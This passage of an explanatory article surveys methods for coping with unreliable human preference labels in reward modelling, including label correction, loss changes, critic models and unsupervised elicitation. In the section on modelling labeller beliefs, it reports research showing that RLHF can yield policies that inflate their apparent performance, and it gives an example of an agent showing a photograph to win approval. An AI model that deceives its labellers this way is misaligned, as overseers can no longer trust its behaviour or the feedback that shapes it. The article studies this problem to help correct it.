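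4. People label a small batch next to the reversed ones, where the reward model disagrees less strongly.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the more trustworthy machine labels. The process then starts again from the ranking.

On HH-RLHF, a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels 74.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.6 per cent when humans labelled 6 per cent of the dataset, but barely improved when they instead labelled the same number of pairs chosen at random. Without any human labels, accuracy was still about 75 per cent after five rounds of the process.

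The reference labels make these results hard to interpret. The experiment used existing datasets, so the "human" labels were ones the researchers already had. They first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed those that differed from its predictions (25 per cent of HH-RLHF and 20 per cent of the summarisation dataset), and treated the resulting labels as correct. Such labels should be much easier for a reward model to learn than the originals. When Yeh and colleagues trained a model on the unmodified HH-RLHF, it correctly predicted only 72 per cent of the test labels. The 89.6 per cent therefore partly reflects agreement between one reward model and another.

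Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues checked whether the reversals were an improvement. They trained policies on HH-RLHF with each set of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the policies' answers with those of the starting model. The policy trained on the original labels won 51.0 per cent of the time, the one trained on the reversed labels 55.7 per cent, and the one trained on RLTHF's labels 58.1 per cent. These comparisons depend on another language model's judgement rather than on the reference labels.

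RLTHF can't correct a mistake that the language model makes consistently. If GPT-4o mislabels every example of a certain kind in the same way, the reward model learns the mistake and its scores strongly match the wrong labels, so those labels aren't sent to people for correction. The developers do have people check a small sample from the top of the reward model's ranking, less than 0.1 per cent of the data, for a serious mismatch, but that sample could easily miss a rare kind of error.

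### Changing the loss

Some methods leave the labels alone and reduce their influence on training. Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a fixed probability α of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − α) × ln P − α × ln(1 − P)

Here P is the model's probability that the labelled winner is better. The ordinary loss always falls as P rises, so training on a single pair would widen the score gap without limit. The smoothed loss is lowest at P = 1 − α, so with α at 0.1, training stops widening the gap at 2.2 points.

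Label smoothing does little to reduce the effect of an individual wrong label. If the reward model correctly scores one answer two points above another, a wrong label pushes against that gap with a strength of 0.88 under the ordinary loss and 0.78 under the smoothed one. Smoothing mainly prevents overconfidence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found it helpful on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the strongest preferences, where an ordinary reward model quickly fitted superficial patterns.

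Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it. If labellers flip a share e of the labels at random, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e) × loss for the label − e × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

The corrected loss equals, on average, the loss that correct labels would have given. At a flip rate e of 0.25, it is 1.5 times the loss for the given label minus half the loss for the reversed label. The developer has to know e, and the correction works only if e is the same for every pair.

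**Posterior label correction.** Methods published in 2026 try to treat each pair according to its own evidence. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, modify DPO so that each label counts partly as correct, partly as reversed and partly as a tie. The evidence is the policy's implied score difference for the pair, measured relative to the recent average:

z = (score difference − recent average) / recent spread

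A strongly negative z means the policy favours the rejected answer much more than usual. In a simplified version with all the method's settings at one, a z of −2 gives the "reversed" case 96 per cent of the weight, so training pushes the policy towards the answer the labeller rejected. The method uses ordinary DPO when z is 0, where the three cases have equal weight, and early in training, before the policy has learned enough for z to be very informative.

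Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, policies trained this way beat ordinary DPO 60.5 per cent of the time on average, and 41.2 per cent of the time in the worst combination. The next-best method averaged 55.5 per cent. The main judge was an open reward model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared answers to 200 prompts from one benchmark, the method won 56.75 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 56.5 per cent for an older method.

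Cho and colleagues deliberately flipped some labels to test whether the method could identify wrong ones. With 20 per cent flipped, it gave a flipped label more "reversed" weight than an unflipped one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But with 5 per cent flipped, it gave more than a quarter of the total weight to "reversed". Some of this may reflect mistakes in the original data. Some may also arise because the method measures each pair against the average, so a correctly labelled pair gets a negative z if the policy is merely less sure about it than usual. They warn that the weights are not an audit of the dataset, and that the evidence may mislead when the policy and its starting model share systematic errors.

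Where several people have labelled each pair, developers can use Dawid and Skene's estimates to weight the pairs in the loss. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, first run the algorithm with three possible answers (A, B or a tie) to estimate the true preference and each labeller's reliability. They drop the pairs it classes as ties, then give the remaining pairs more weight in DPO when reliable labellers agree. The penalty for disagreement is mild. If five equally reliable people split three to two, the pair gets about 58 per cent of the weight of a unanimous one, and the lowest possible weight is only slightly less.

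On MultiPref, the method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. Dropping the pairs that labellers had marked as least confident raised it to 45.2 per cent, so about half the gain did not require estimating any labeller's reliability. Reweighting also increased the share of pairs classed as ties from 12 to 29 per cent. With a different base model, the method slightly lowered the win rate on the same benchmark.

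The method is weakest for people who labelled few pairs. Some of MultiPref's 227 labellers got very low reliability scores, which Huang, Zong and colleagues attribute to a lack of data. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labellers, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The method also assumes that each pair has one true preference, so it would count someone who always likes short answers as unreliable if the rest of the group likes long ones.

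**Optimal transport.** If ten answers are almost identical and nine have the label "good", the tenth label is suspect even if only one person ever saw that answer. Pan and colleagues turn this idea into a training method called SelectiveRM. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible, like shifting heaps of soil. Here one distribution consists of the examples with their recorded labels, and the other of the same examples with the reward model's predicted labels. The cost of matching example i with example j is

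difference in meaning between i and j + difference between i's label and the prediction for j

SelectiveRM uses a form of optimal transport to match labeled examples with the model's predictions. If an example's label differs from those of similar examples, it matches poorly, because the predictions for examples close in meaning differ from its label. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every example, but SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the data, so it leaves out the worst matches and trains on the rest.

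Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and tested on the unmodified versions. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training and 0.063 with SelectiveRM. On a safety dataset, the two figures were 0.089 and 0.057. Policies trained with these reward models improved less than the reward models did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score on one safety benchmark rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

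SelectiveRM should keep a share of the data roughly equal to the share of correct labels, which developers usually don't know. It also needs correct labels to fit their neighbours better than wrong ones do. If labellers called 95 of 100 zirconias diamonds, SelectiveRM would tend to discard the five correctly labelled stones because their labels would differ from those of most similar stones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which the noise imitates the patterns in clean data.

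### Modelling what the labeller could know

A developer may know in advance which judgements a labeller is likely to get wrong, such as whether legal advice is accurate. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how well a labeller's feedback is expected to match the labeller's real preferences. They report that the resulting preference models give more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

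For example, the reliability number β, which multiplies the score difference, can depend on the comparison as well as the person. In the earlier example of friendly and accurate answers, careful labellers would have made accuracy worth 2.94 points and friendliness 2.20. Real labellers often misjudged accuracy, so the reward model learned only 0.36 points for it and 1.82 for friendliness. If the developer knows that β is about 0.12 for comparisons of accuracy and 0.83 for comparisons of friendliness, they can recover the original values by dividing the learned points by β. An accurate but cold answer then scores higher than a friendly but wrong one, as it would have with careful labellers.

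The correction depends heavily on those guesses. If the developer set β for accuracy at 0.2 instead of 0.12, accuracy would be worth 1.8 points, and the friendly but wrong answer would still win. The method also can't repair comparisons in which most labellers prefer the worse answer. A small positive β would exaggerate their mistake, and a β of zero would ignore their labels.

When labellers can't see everything that happened, designers can model what the labellers believe. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when labellers have only a partial view, RLHF under certain conditions produces policies that inflate their apparent performance or go to excessive trouble to make a good impression. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting feedback through an explicit model of the labeller's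 beliefs.

Suppose labellers rate what a camera shows from 0 to 1. One image looks exactly like a diamond, and they are 99 per cent sure that it is one and not a photograph. They rate it 0.99. In another, the edge of a sheet of paper is visible, so they are 90 per cent sure that they are looking at a photograph, and they rate it 0.10. If d is the value they place on a real diamond and p the value they place on a photograph, then

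0.99d + 0.01p = 0.99
0.10d + 0.90p = 0.10

The solution is d = 1 and p = 0. The designers can conclude that labellers don't value photographs, and can penalise the agent when the designers know it has held up a photograph, even though labellers approved the image.

If every photograph were perfect, the designers would have only the first equation, which many pairs of values satisfy. They also need to know the labellers' beliefs fairly precisely. If they wrongly thought that labellers were certain of seeing a diamond in the first image and a photograph in the second, they would conclude that photographs are worth 0.10.

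### Critics that help the labeller

Another method is to give labellers some of the knowledge they lack. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code by hand and described each one as if they had just found it. Since the researchers knew where these bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had caught them. They then trained the critic with RLHF.

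OpenAI reported that its CriticGPT model caught more bugs than people paid to review code, and that reviewers with its help outperformed those without it 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, it found hundreds of errors, although most of those tasks didn't involve code. This is good evidence that people miss real mistakes in data they rate flawless. It doesn't provide an error rate for the dataset, because the researchers were looking for examples that the critic could fault.

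CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. A labeller who believed one of these reports would mark down correct code, producing a false negative. Reviewers working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

That benefit depends on labellers checking the assistant's verdicts. Suppose the assistant is wrong about ten answers in 100, and a labeller who checks every verdict carefully would notice eight of those mistakes. A labeller who checks only half of the verdicts will notice about four, leaving six wrong labels instead of two. These remaining errors come from the assistant, so they are more likely to follow a pattern than a person's slips.

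Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this risk in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) by having people check the factual accuracy of AI outputs with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. Using the AI's confidence to decide whether to take its rating or a person's also gave better results than relying on either alone. This method resembles RLTHF's division of labour and has the same weakness when the AI is confidently wrong.

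### A few good labels or many poor ones

All this help costs money that developers could spend on more labels. Suppose they have $1,000 for labelling stones. An expert charges $5 a label and makes random mistakes 1 per cent of the time. Crowd workers charge 50 cents and make them 20 per cent of the time. By the label-flipping formula, N labels with flip rate e are worth about N × (1 − 2e)² perfect ones:

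| | Labels bought | Flip rate | Equivalent perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | 200 | 1% | 192 |
| **Crowd workers** | 2,000 | 20% | 720 |

The crowd workers are much better value if their mistakes are random. If they also call every zirconia a diamond, a model can't learn the difference from their labels, however many there are, and the developers would do better to spend part of the budget on the expert's labels for zirconias.

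Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using yes-or-no language tasks from Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments. They found that it was best to buy many cheap labels, a few good ones, or a mixture, depending on the budget and prices. Where a mixture was best, training on both kinds gave higher accuracy for less money than either kind alone. With the labelling budget fixed, putting a few worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Such examples can't teach a model much about a subject, but they probably help it recognise which of the things it already knows the task requires, much as Turner's labels are meant to pick out a diamond concept that the agent already has.

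These were classification tasks that the models had largely learned during pretraining. A few good labels may be less effective for a value that a model doesn't already represent.

Unreliable comparisons can also be more useful for correcting training examples than for preference optimization. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) simulated unreliable supervision with small language models and with people working under time limits. A model first learned from flawed example answers. Training it further with DPO on equally unreliable comparisons did not improve it. It worked better to use the comparisons to decide whether to replace an example answer with one of the model's own, and then retrain on the revised examples. A likely reason is that a wrong comparison then puts only one worse answer into the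 training set, whereas DPO can keep pushing the model away from a good answer and towards a bad one.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with human labels entirely. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds mutually consistent. It gives each candidate set a score:

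score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − number of contradictions

To get each log probability, the researchers give the model all the other examples with their labels and measure the probability it assigns to the remaining example's label. If the labels follow a concept the model has learned, each one should be easy to predict from the rest. The second term penalises logical conflicts, such as "A is better than B" together with "B is better than A". Without it, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

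The search starts with a few random labels. At each step, it picks an example, has the model label it based on the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. The model then trains on the final labels.

The method worked about as well as training on the benchmarks' correct labels, and better than training on crowd workers' labels, for checking mathematical answers, identifying common misconceptions and judging which of two responses is more helpful. In another test, which was to guess an author's gender from a piece of writing, people are right about 60 per cent of the time and the method was right about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers also used the method's labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant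 based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both the reward model and the assistant outperformed versions trained on human labels.

The method avoids human errors only to the extent that the model's most natural concept is the right one. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the search did no better than chance, because the model had no reason to favour that preference over any other. A coherent set of labels can also be wrong. Labelling stones as "clear and sparkling" could be as predictable and free of contradictions as labelling them as "diamonds". Similarly, "what a typical person would believe" might be as coherent as "what is true", particularly in a model trained on human writing. The results suggest that truth was the more natural concept on these tasks, but the researchers could tell only because they had correct labels for comparison.

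### Where the correction comes from

Most of these methods need information that is free of the error they are meant to remove. Dawid and Skene's algorithm could recover the right labels in the first example because Anna's mistakes were independent of the others'. Label flipping needs most labels on similar pairs to be right. CriticGPT was trained on bugs whose locations the researchers knew, and internal coherence maximisation relies on a concept the model learned before it saw any labels.

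The source can be much smaller than the dataset. A laboratory test of 50 zirconias would show the designers which labellers to distrust on such stones, and they could then correct or discard thousands of other labels. But they would first have to suspect that zirconias were a problem, and the statistical methods would give them no reason to if every labeller and model had made the same mistake.
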